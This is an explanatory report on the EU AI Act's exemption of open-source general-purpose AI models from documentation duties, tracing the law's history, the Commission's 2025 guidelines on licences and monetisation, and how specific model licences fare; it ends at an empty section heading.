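# Should open-source general-purpose AI models be exempt from the EU AI Act's documentation duties?

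## What the Act asks of model providers and what it excuses open-source providers from

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules are stricter for riskier products. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the trained components on which companies build many of those products. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

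Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into a variety of products. This definition is broad, so the European Commission, which supervises model providers through its AI Office, uses an indicative test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers it acquires in training, including its weights) typically takes that much computation. A billion parameters is small by current standards, so the duties reach well beyond the few laboratories building the most advanced models.

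A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. A Californian company that posts a model for free download in Europe is therefore a provider. A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, usually someone else's. Downstream providers often retrain the model a little on their own data. On the Commission's reading, they become providers of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

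### What every provider owes

Article 53(1) sets four duties: documentation for regulators, documentation for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The regulator documentation is a technical file that the provider writes, keeps current and hands over when the AI Office asks. National authorities can have it too, and the Commission's guidance lets them ask the AI Office to request it for them. Annex XI, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, lists the minimum contents:

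- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it fits into, its acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions needed to integrate it
- the training process, with the main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the developers optimised the model to do
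- the data for training, testing and validation: its type and origin, how the developers obtained, selected and cleaned it, how much there was, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and for bias
- the computing power and time that training took
- known or estimated energy consumption

The level of detail required in the technical documentation varies with the model's size and risk profile. Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider to include evaluation results, but the part of Annex XI that describes what an account of the evaluation should contain (criteria, metrics and the method for finding limitations) binds only providers of models with systemic risk. Providers of other models must report some results, but the Act does not specify how many or in what form.

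Providers must offer the downstream documentation to companies that intend to integrate the model, even if no regulator has requested it. Annex XII sets a shorter minimum list for this documentation. It repeats the general description and the integration requirements, and adds the software versions, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. It also requires the type, provenance and curation of the data. It omits compute, energy use, design rationale and evaluation results.

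Article 53(1)(b) requires more than the items listed in Annex XII. The documentation must also give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. A provider could fill in every item and still fail to comply if a company reading the result could not tell where the model tends to go wrong. Providers may protect trade secrets, which limits how far the duty goes in practice.

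Annex III of the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, a firm that builds software for filtering job applications on another company's model will therefore have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance and technical documentation. The firm can test its own product, but it cannot reconstruct how the model's developer chose and cleaned the training data, so it depends on what the developer is willing or obliged to disclose.

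The two remaining duties in Article 53(1) mainly protect people outside this supply chain. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, following a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 also requires providers established outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative, which can be a person or a firm, checks that the provider has drawn up the technical file and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the file for ten years after the model reaches the market and supplies it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. Regulators can deal with the representative in place of the provider. If the representative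 has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately inform the AI Office of the reasons.

### What the exemption removes

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a "free and open-source licence", which lets people obtain, use, change and share the model (European Commission, *Article 53*, official online text). To qualify, the provider must also publish the model's parameters, including its weights, and information on its architecture and use. Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative on the same conditions. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk.

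Separate disputes arose over what a licence must permit to satisfy those words and over the rule in the European Commission's *Recital 103* that a provider who monetises a model loses the exemption. The table below shows which duties apply to a model that qualifies and which do not. It is based on the one in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, with an added row for Article 55.

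| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator documentation, Art. 53(1)(a) | Waived | Applies |
| Downstream documentation, Art. 53(1)(b) | Waived | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Authorised representative for non-EU providers, Art. 54 | Waived | Applies |
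| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity, Art. 55 | Does not arise | Applies |

Exempt providers must still cooperate with regulators as necessary under Article 53(3), and the Commission can fine them under Article 101 if they ignore a formal request for documents or information. Neither article has an open-source exception. However, exempt providers don't have to keep a complete file ready in advance, and those based outside the EU don't have to pay someone inside it to check and store the file.

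Downstream providers lose out more clearly, because they have no comparable power to request the documentation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how they can complain to the Commission when a model provider breaches Articles 53 to 55, but a provider that is not required to supply the documentation commits no breach by not supplying it.

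### The lawmakers' two reasons

The lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 102. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no duties. The lawmakers' first reason is that software, data and models that people can freely share, change and pass on can contribute to research and innovation and bring significant growth to the EU economy. The full text is in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*.

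The other reason is that once a provider has published the parameters and the information on architecture and usage, its model "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". This transparency is presumed, so the exemption does not depend on whether a company could learn from a given release what the waived documentation would have contained.

The presumption holds better for some items than others. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, inspect the architecture and run any tests they like on their own machines, which customers of a closed model cannot do. This access can replace documentation of capabilities and limitations, at least for a company with the staff to do the testing. The weights are far less useful for finding out where the training data came from, why the provider made its design choices or how much energy training used.

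In *Recital 104*, lawmakers acknowledged that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law, so they kept the copyright policy and the public summary of training content mandatory. But Article 53(2) waives all of Annex XII, which requires providers to tell companies building on the model where its data came from and how it was curated. The public summary is therefore the only document on data that the Act still guarantees for an exempt model. It has to cover only the content used for training, while Annex XII also covers testing and validation data.

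### Where the exemption stops

Systemic risk is the Act's category for the most capable models, those whose reach or potential for harm could affect the EU market or society at large. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the necessary capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the Commission's 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose AI model, so the exemption applies roughly to models between the two thresholds. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of 25 models worldwide above the higher threshold in February 2025.

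Providers of open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt. Under recital 104, a model's transparency and open licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse its provider from these obligations. The provider must write both sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. It must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

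The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Annex XIII presumes a high market impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not capable or dangerous enough to belong in that category. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category, and an open-source provider that meets the other conditions could then use the exemption. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, which could change how many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties without any amendment to Article 53.

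### The separate exception for open-source systems

People often confuse the exemption with Article 2(12), which is about AI systems. That provision takes open-source systems out of the Act altogether, unless they are high-risk, prohibited by Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which requires disclosure when people interact with an AI or see content it has generated. In practice it exempts much less than it appears to, because the excluded categories carry most of the Act's obligations for systems. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the exception for systems has "little practical effect". Osborne's guide reaches the same conclusion, because the only systems left to exempt are minimal-risk ones, whose providers had no obligations anyway.

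The difference matters most to a downstream provider. If the firm with the recruitment software builds on an exempt model, the developer's waiver does not extend to the firm, which still has to meet the high-risk requirements even if it releases its own product as open source.

Article 25(4) contains another open-source exception, for the makers of tools and components used in high-risk systems, but it expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. Recital 89 encourages developers of those tools and components to publish model cards, the descriptions that developers post alongside a model. This encouragement does not cover general-purpose models either. Their developers must publish some information about architecture and usage to qualify for the exemption from documentation duties, and they can decide what else to include in the model card.

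### Amendments and dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) amended the Act and, among other changes, postponed the high-risk rules. It did not change the exemption for model documentation. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no new or amended passages in Article 53. The Omnibus amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not paragraph 12.

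The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and many products still run on models of that age. Until then, a company building on one of these models cannot rely on the Act to get documentation, even if the model is closed and therefore outside the open-source exemption.

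## How the exemption entered the law, 2021 to 2024

An EU law usually begins as a Commission proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each adopt a position on it, and the three institutions then settle a common text in closed negotiations called trilogues. None of the texts that went into the AI Act trilogues exempted open-source general-purpose models from documentation duties. The Commission had proposed no such duties, and the Council wanted them to cover open-source releases too. Parliament exempted open-source components but not foundation models, its term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

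### The Commission's and the Council's texts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use. *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) noted that the proposal did not mention open source. In recital 60 the Commission asked suppliers of pre-trained models, among others, to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build and use AI systems. Beyond that request, the proposal required nothing of a developer who posted a model online unless the model became part of a high-risk system.

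In May 2022, governments in the Council discussed a French text whose definition of general-purpose AI systems included open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Alex Engler, writing for the American think tank Brookings (2022), objected that this would create legal liability for open-source models and undermine their development, which could leave large technology companies with even more control over AI. Engler contrasted the French text with the Council's earlier approach, which exempted open-source AI until someone used it for a high-risk application, as quoted in Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022).

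The Council of the EU's position of December 2022, set out in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept open source in the definition of general-purpose systems. The definition covered these systems however their providers released them, including as pre-trained models that still needed work. If such a system could be used in a high-risk product, its provider would have to meet an adapted version of the requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission would set within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The provider would also have to keep technical documentation for ten years and give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply.

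Two exemptions were available, neither specific to open source. The Act would not cover systems that developers built and used solely for scientific research. Providers could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that later learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures to prevent more. Open developers would struggle to meet this condition because they cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

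Business groups and open-source advocates both disliked the result. The employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that the knock-on effect on open source was unknown and asked for an impact assessment. Creative Commons, in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022), asked for a tailored approach to the sharing and use of open-source tools.

### Parliament's exemption left foundation models out

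Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the file, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 2(5e) of the amendments, published in full the following January (European Parliament, 2024), exempted AI components under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system or of one subject to the prohibitions or transparency rules. The provision ended: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3."

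Article 28b then listed the duties of foundation model providers and applied them expressly to models under free and open-source licences. The committee text already excluded these models from the exemption. Open Future's *Joint IMCO-LIBE report adopted in committee* concluded that open-source models would have the same obligations as all others.

Recital 12b complicates this. Article 28b applied to models that a provider made available on the market or put into service, but the recital stated that posting open-source components on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. A volunteer group could therefore have argued that it had no duties. A company that released a model openly and sold technical support for it would have had a much weaker case, because the recital gave paid support as a possible sign of commercial activity.

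Parliament proposed duties that went well beyond documentation. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data for bias, test their models, limit energy use, run a quality management system and register each model in an EU database. They would also have to write "extensive technical documentation" for downstream providers and keep it for ten years. For generative models, they would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

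Parliament justified all this in recital 60g by noting that downstream companies have no control over how a foundation model is developed. It saw a power imbalance that called for a fair sharing of responsibilities.

### The coalition paper of July 2023

On 26 July 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, and five other organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper for the negotiators. The others were Creative Commons, which maintains open copyright licences; GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models; LAION, a non-profit that releases datasets and models; and Open Future. They made five recommendations:

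1. Define "AI component". Parliament had used the term without a definition, so developers could not tell which parts of a project the draft covered.
2. Make clear that developing open-source components collaboratively, or posting them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Support Parliament's plan for an AI Office, and give open-source developers a part in its deliberations.
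4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions, including through public demonstrations, without losing the research exemption.
5. Set proportionate requirements for foundation models, with different treatment for different uses and ways of developing them.

The second recommendation rests on the idea that upstream projects, which make parts for other people's products, should not have to meet the rules for products. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might regulate such projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". The coalition pointed to two other EU bills of the time, on cybersecurity and product liability. Both aimed to exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction and placed the obligations on the manufacturer that built it into a product.

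The coalition also argued that volunteer projects could not carry out some of the duties Parliament proposed. A quality management system typically requires a final product to aim at and staff who know the law. Open projects often train on borrowed computing clusters, so only the cluster's owner can measure energy use accurately. An informal group may have nobody to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

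The software analogy is weakest on documentation. As the coalition itself said, source code is usually enough to explain how ordinary software behaves, but a finished AI system does not reveal how its developers trained it. Obligations on the downstream company therefore work only if somebody upstream supplies that information.

The coalition answered that open projects already document their work. It called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open-source project because it helps newcomers contribute and helps users know what to expect. It described model cards as covering architecture, intended and out-of-scope uses, evaluation metrics, training data and ethical considerations. As examples of openness, it noted that EleutherAI had documented and released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training dataset, and that BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,200 researchers, had released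 its BLOOM model with a search engine for the training data. It also cited the Lensa app, which a reporter found had produced sexualised images of women. Open access to LAION's dataset allowed people to identify training images that encouraged this. But all three examples depend on open training data, which the exemption does not require, so they provide little evidence about developers who publish weights and a short model card.

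### How much exemption the coalition asked for

The coalition asked for two tiers of duties for foundation models. The lower tier would apply to every foundation model, open or closed, that was put into service or made available on the market. It would include risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and the summary of copyrighted training data. The remaining duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. Paul Keller announced the paper in Open Future's post of the same title (2023), writing that it "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models.

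The second recommendation makes that less clear. If a model counts as a component, and posting a component does not bring its developer under the Act, then a non-commercial release would also be exempt from the lower tier. The coalition did not explain how the two recommendations fit together. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, had earlier gone further, telling policymakers in Brussels that they needed to exempt developers from the Act. Still, for open-source models on the market, the coalition was willing to accept the documentation duty that the final Act waives.

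Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked at Hugging Face, took a similar view a week later. He thought a quality management system might be expensive for research labs and small companies. He did not count model and dataset documentation among the costly requirements, and called it "much needed". He added that good model cards could already supply a considerable amount of the information the draft required for high-risk systems.

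### The case against lighter treatment

Ryan Carrier, chief executive of the AI certification body ForHumanity, rejected the coalition's approach. He told Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, that open source was an "excuse to take no responsibility and no accountability". He argued that companies with legal duties could no longer rely on tools whose makers offered no assurances, warranties or indemnities, so somebody would have to evaluate each open-source product and vouch for it. He thought open-source communities could continue if they found a way to collect the compliance information and take on the liability.

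This prediction was too strong. Open-source licences routinely disclaim warranties, yet by the coalition's figures open-source software makes up more than three quarters of the components in a typical software stack. In recital 60g, Parliament made the narrower point that a company can accept liability for a model and still lack the facts it needs to comply, whether or not anyone upstream offers a warranty. The coalition partly agreed, conceding in its paper that openness and transparency are not enough on their own and that AI also needs standards, oversight and clear liability.

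Others defended the coalition in the same article. Adam Leon Smith, who chaired a technology group at BCS, the British professional body for computing, argued that regulators should focus on the use of AI rather than its creation. He also said that open-source culture already provides much of the transparency that safe use requires. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, objected that only the biggest companies could easily understand and comply with the Act. She also considered acceptable use policies incompatible with open-source licences, which let anyone use the code for any purpose.

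### The December 2023 deal

By the autumn, the main dispute in the trilogues was whether foundation models should have binding rules at all. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules for high-impact models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. France, Germany and Italy opposed this. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they asked for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, in a joint document of 18 November.

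The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, according to *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026). They were still updating the draft on 21 January 2024, the date on the version in *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (Schoenherr, 2024). The Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

France and Germany had wanted a single category of model under self-regulation, but the final Act has binding rules and two categories, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains. So the push for a stricter tier came from Spain. The coalition had proposed its own threshold, which would have covered open models too. Neither the Council's nor Parliament's opening position contained the clause that denies the exemption to open-source models with systemic risk, so those texts do not show who proposed it.

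### What the coalition got

The table compares the main duties in Parliament's Article 28b with the coalition's proposal and with the final rules for open-source models that qualify for the exemption.

| Duty in Parliament's text | Coalition's proposal | Final Act, exempt model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | Lower tier | Not required |
| Data governance | Lower tier | Not required |
| Technical documentation for downstream providers | Lower tier | Waived |
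| Summary of copyrighted training data | Lower tier | Required, for all training content |
| Testing for performance and safety | Upper tier only | Not required |
| Limiting and measuring energy use | Upper tier only | Not required |
| Quality management system | Upper tier only | Not required |
| Registration in an EU database | Upper tier only | Not required |
| Keeping documentation for ten years | Upper tier only | Not required |

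Lawmakers adopted the two-tier structure but put far fewer requirements in the lower tier, and they exempted open-source models from the documentation duty. The coalition had argued that the duty was acceptable because open projects document their work anyway. Lawmakers used a similar premise, the presumed transparency in recital 102, to justify dropping it.

The other four recommendations had mixed results. The Act's articles still do not define "AI component", though recital 103 lists what the term covers. Under the same recital, posting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. This falls short of what the coalition wanted, because a developer who gives a general-purpose model away can still be its provider. The AI Office exists, and outside groups can give their views through an advisory forum. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific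 research, as the Council had proposed, but the separate exclusion for research and testing before release still does not cover real-world testing.

Parliament introduced the training-data summary requirement, and its phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" remains in Article 53. Parliament's version covered only generative models and copyrighted data, while the final text covers every general-purpose model and all training content. The coalition had accepted the narrower version for open models. Article 28b did not require a separate copyright policy, so that duty entered the text after Parliament's vote.

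## Which models count as open source: the dispute of 2024 and 2025

Article 53(2) names four rights that a free and open-source licence must grant, but it does not specify what conditions a developer may attach to them. People could usually tell whether ordinary software was open source by checking whether its licence had been approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. This works for software because the licence covers the source code, which shows how the program works. AI developers, however, can release a model's weights under an approved licence and withhold the data and code that produced them.

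### The open-washing critique

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) called this practice open-washing in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. The two language researchers, from Radboud University, examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open. They rated each text generator on 14 dimensions. Five covered what the developer released: training code, training data, fine-tuning data, and the weights before and after fine-tuning. Six covered documentation, from a model card to a peer-reviewed paper, and three covered the licence and means of access. A model scored one point for each open dimension, half a point for a partly open one and nothing for a closed one.

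About a third of the text generators came with weights and little else. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, while smaller projects such as BloomZ, a chat model from the BigScience collaboration, ranked near the top. BloomZ's developers published their training code and described their data in detail. Meta released only scripts for running Llama 2 and described its data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

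The researchers feared that the AI Act would reward this behaviour. If a licence alone qualified a model for the exemption, a provider could publish the weights, which they considered the least informative part of a model, without having to document the rest. They compared this to fair-trade coffee, where they believed multinationals had adopted the label and then weakened the standard. They wanted regulators to treat openness as a matter of degree, and suggested bands like those on EU energy labels.

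A graded score is less useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether a duty applies. The survey also gave every dimension equal weight, so a peer-reviewed paper counted as much as the training data, though it acknowledged that other weightings were possible. The adopted Article 53(2) requires more than a licence, but it does not require training data or training code, so the researchers' main concern still stands.

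### From the consultation to the guidelines

In April 2025 the OSI wrote to the Commission about what should count as open source under the Act. So did a group of members of the European Parliament led by Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, and Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirate Party. On 22 April the Commission opened a consultation with a working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The consultation closed on 22 May, and the Commission published the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, on 18 July.

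The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it will follow its own reading. A provider that reads the exemption more broadly therefore risks a fine and would have to persuade the court of its reading.

The April working paper presumed that a text or image model was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 operations. In July the Commission raised this threshold to 10^23, explaining that its examples of models below the new threshold were research models from non-commercial groups. This helped the smallest open developers without changing the licence rules, because developers of models that small normally have no duties under Article 53 and so do not need the exemption.

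### The four rights

A model qualifies only if its licence grants all four rights, which the European Commission explains as follows:

- **Access:** anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users for safety and security, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use:** the provider does not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it.
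- **Modification:** anyone can alter the model freely.
- **Distribution:** people can pass on the model and their modified versions. The licence may require them to credit the original developer, keep the copyright notice and share under the same or comparable terms.

Unlike the working paper, the July text also lists clauses that disqualify a licence: limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on distribution, extra licensing above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for specific uses.

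The Commission was less clear about bans on harmful uses. Paragraph 80 of the guidelines calls for use "without any restrictions" apart from terms on attribution and onward distribution. Yet paragraph 84 lets developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the bans are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The working paper had allowed only conditions requiring attribution and onward distribution under comparable terms.

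Paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception to paragraph 80, but the legal basis for that exception is weak. Article 53(2) does not mention safety restrictions, and recital 102 describes models that people can "freely" use. The exception also conflicts with the OSI's definition of open-source software, under which a licence may not exclude particular fields of use.

Without the exception, though, some of the most transparent models would be excluded. BigScience released BloomZ's weights under a Responsible AI Licence, which restricts harmful uses. Under paragraph 80 alone, BloomZ would not qualify, but a model with weights published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence could, even if its developer explained very little about the training. BloomZ may not qualify even under paragraph 84, because its licence also requires users to disclose that its text is machine-generated, even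 when the use is harmless.

### What counts as monetisation

Recital 103 denies the exemption to providers who monetise their models. In April the Commission interpreted monetisation to include technical support and other paid services, except in transactions between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets). This would have denied the exemption to companies that give their software away and sell support for it, a common open-source business model.

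The final guidelines allow paid support, plug-ins and even premium versions of the model, as long as nobody has to buy them and the open model remains free to use. A provider still loses the exemption if:

- the model is free for academics but costs money for commercial users or above a certain scale
- users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access
- the model does not work, or people cannot reach it, without a paid service
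- the provider offers the model only on its own platform and charges for entry or shows paid advertisements there

The Commission became stricter about why providers may collect personal data. Following recital 103, the working paper had allowed them to use it to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines accept only security. If people have to hand over personal data for any other purpose to get or use the model, the Commission treats this like a charge.

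### What an exempt provider must publish

The weights and the information on architecture and usage must be clear enough for people to use, modify and distribute the model. The working paper added little to this requirement. Under the July guidelines, the usage information must cover at least the input and output types, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools.

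This restores much of what the waived downstream documentation would have covered. An exempt provider has to publish this information, which is better for a small company than having to ask for it. But the guidelines do not specify a format or level of detail, or require anything on where the data came from or how the developers curated it. A model card that only explained how to run the model would not be enough, because it would leave out the limitations.

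### Training data

The Commission did not require open developers to release their training data because Article 53(2) does not require it. Its guidelines, like recital 104, address the lack of information on data through the copyright policy and public summary of training content that exempt providers must still produce.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that disclosing training data can expose a company to commercial and legal risk. Mistral treats its datasets and training methods as proprietary, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as writing, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". The OSI took a middle position in its October 2024 definition of open-source AI. Developers must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they do not have to release all of it. The AI Act's exemption requires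 less than the OSI's definition does.

The critics maintained their objection after the guidelines appeared. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that continues the Radboud researchers' ratings, covered Mistral 3 on the day of its release, 2 December 2025. Liesenfeld (2025) welcomed a strong European model but accused Mistral of open-washing because it had published the weights but kept the training data secret. He named Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, as a more open alternative.

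The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Mistral Large 3*, the largest model in the family, lists downloadable weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. The Index found no information on training or fine-tuning data, no training code and no datasheet. It also describes the model card as mostly about running the model, but that judgement is unreliable because the link it gives leads to a model from a different company, MiniMax.

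Liesenfeld argued that without documented data, "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". The claim is too strong for performance, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can test the model on their own tasks. But they cannot rule out that published test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's benchmark scores. The argument is stronger for compliance, since a company cannot tell from the weights whether the developers checked their data for bias.

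The Index and the exemption use different criteria. The Index's April 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open, places Meta's Llama 4 above Mistral Large 3. But Mistral Large 3, licensed under Apache 2.0, passes the Commission's licence test, while Llama 4 does not.

### Testing the Llama licence

Meta introduced Llama 3 in 2024 as "the next generation of our state-of-the-art open source large language model". Its licence allows people to modify the model and pass it on, but there are problems with the licence's terms on access and use.

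Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that people had to complete a consent form to get Llama's weights. The Commission's guidelines allow this if the form serves safety and does not discriminate unfairly. But if Meta required personal data for any purpose other than security, the Commission would treat the form as a kind of payment.

Companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly active users need a separate licence from Meta to use Llama 3. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an analysis of the model's terms, companies above the threshold "must suspend licensed activities unless and until Meta expressly authorizes continued use". Very few companies are that large, so the clause doesn't affect most developers in practice. But the Commission lists extra licensing above a set number of monthly users as an example of a disqualifying clause.

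The Llama 4 licence adds a restriction on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta does not license them to individuals living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, according to the copy of the terms held by ScanCode LicenseDB. All the models that Meta released as Llama 4 are multimodal. People in the EU may use products that contain them, but a company based there cannot build such a product under this licence. The licence therefore fails the requirement that anyone interested can obtain the model.

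When Meta first announced this policy in 2024, its spokesperson Kate McLaughlin cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as quoted in Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*.

Paragraph 84 might allow Llama's bans on harmful uses, but the licence would still not qualify, because it must grant all four rights. A court might be more lenient about the user threshold, since the licence still lets nearly everyone use the model. The exclusion of EU companies would be much harder to defend, because lawmakers justified the exemption partly by its benefits for the EU economy.

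For the largest Llama models, the licence may not matter. The European Commission's working paper gives a formula for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters active each time the model processes a token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in training. Meta says it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless Meta rebutted that presumption, the model could not be exempt under any licence.

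### Newer and narrower licences

Meta's strategy has since changed. In September 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it published the weights of another version, Muse Spark Open (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

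Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" rather than open source. Meta argues that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. It published a model card with safety results and chose a licence with "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". If the other developers have to pay or negotiate, the licence fails the Commission's test.

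Meta may in any case have no use for the waiver of the duty to appoint an EU representative. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its closed model Muse Spark names an Irish subsidiary as the provider, and a provider established in the EU does not need a representative.

Mistral has also moved away from fully open licences. Its coding model Devstral 2 is free only for companies with monthly revenue below $20 million, according to The Stack's *Mistral's latest open-weights coding model has a new license with revenue limits*. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 under its own Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight licence. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), companies can use the model internally or build it into their products, but anyone who sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence for all commercial use. Moonshot, the Chinese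 developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell such access once their group revenue reaches $20 million.

These terms closely match the Commission's examples of disqualifying clauses. Under the Commission's interpretation, Mistral must produce both sets of documentation for Large 4, even if the model poses no systemic risk. It would not have had to do so for Large 3 if that model was below the systemic-risk threshold and Mistral had published enough information about its use.

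Compute could also decide the matter for the new models. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so by the Commission's formula it would reach 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion training tokens. Mistral Large 4, with about 50 billion, would reach that level after roughly 33 trillion. Mistral also gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) between its preview and the release of the weights, which adds to the total.

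## Whether exempt models give companies the documentation they need, August 2025 to December 2026

A company that builds on an exempt model gets the weights, some information on architecture and use, and whatever else the developer chooses to write. How much more information it needs depends on what it is building, and small companies have the fewest staff to supply the rest.

### What small companies have asked for

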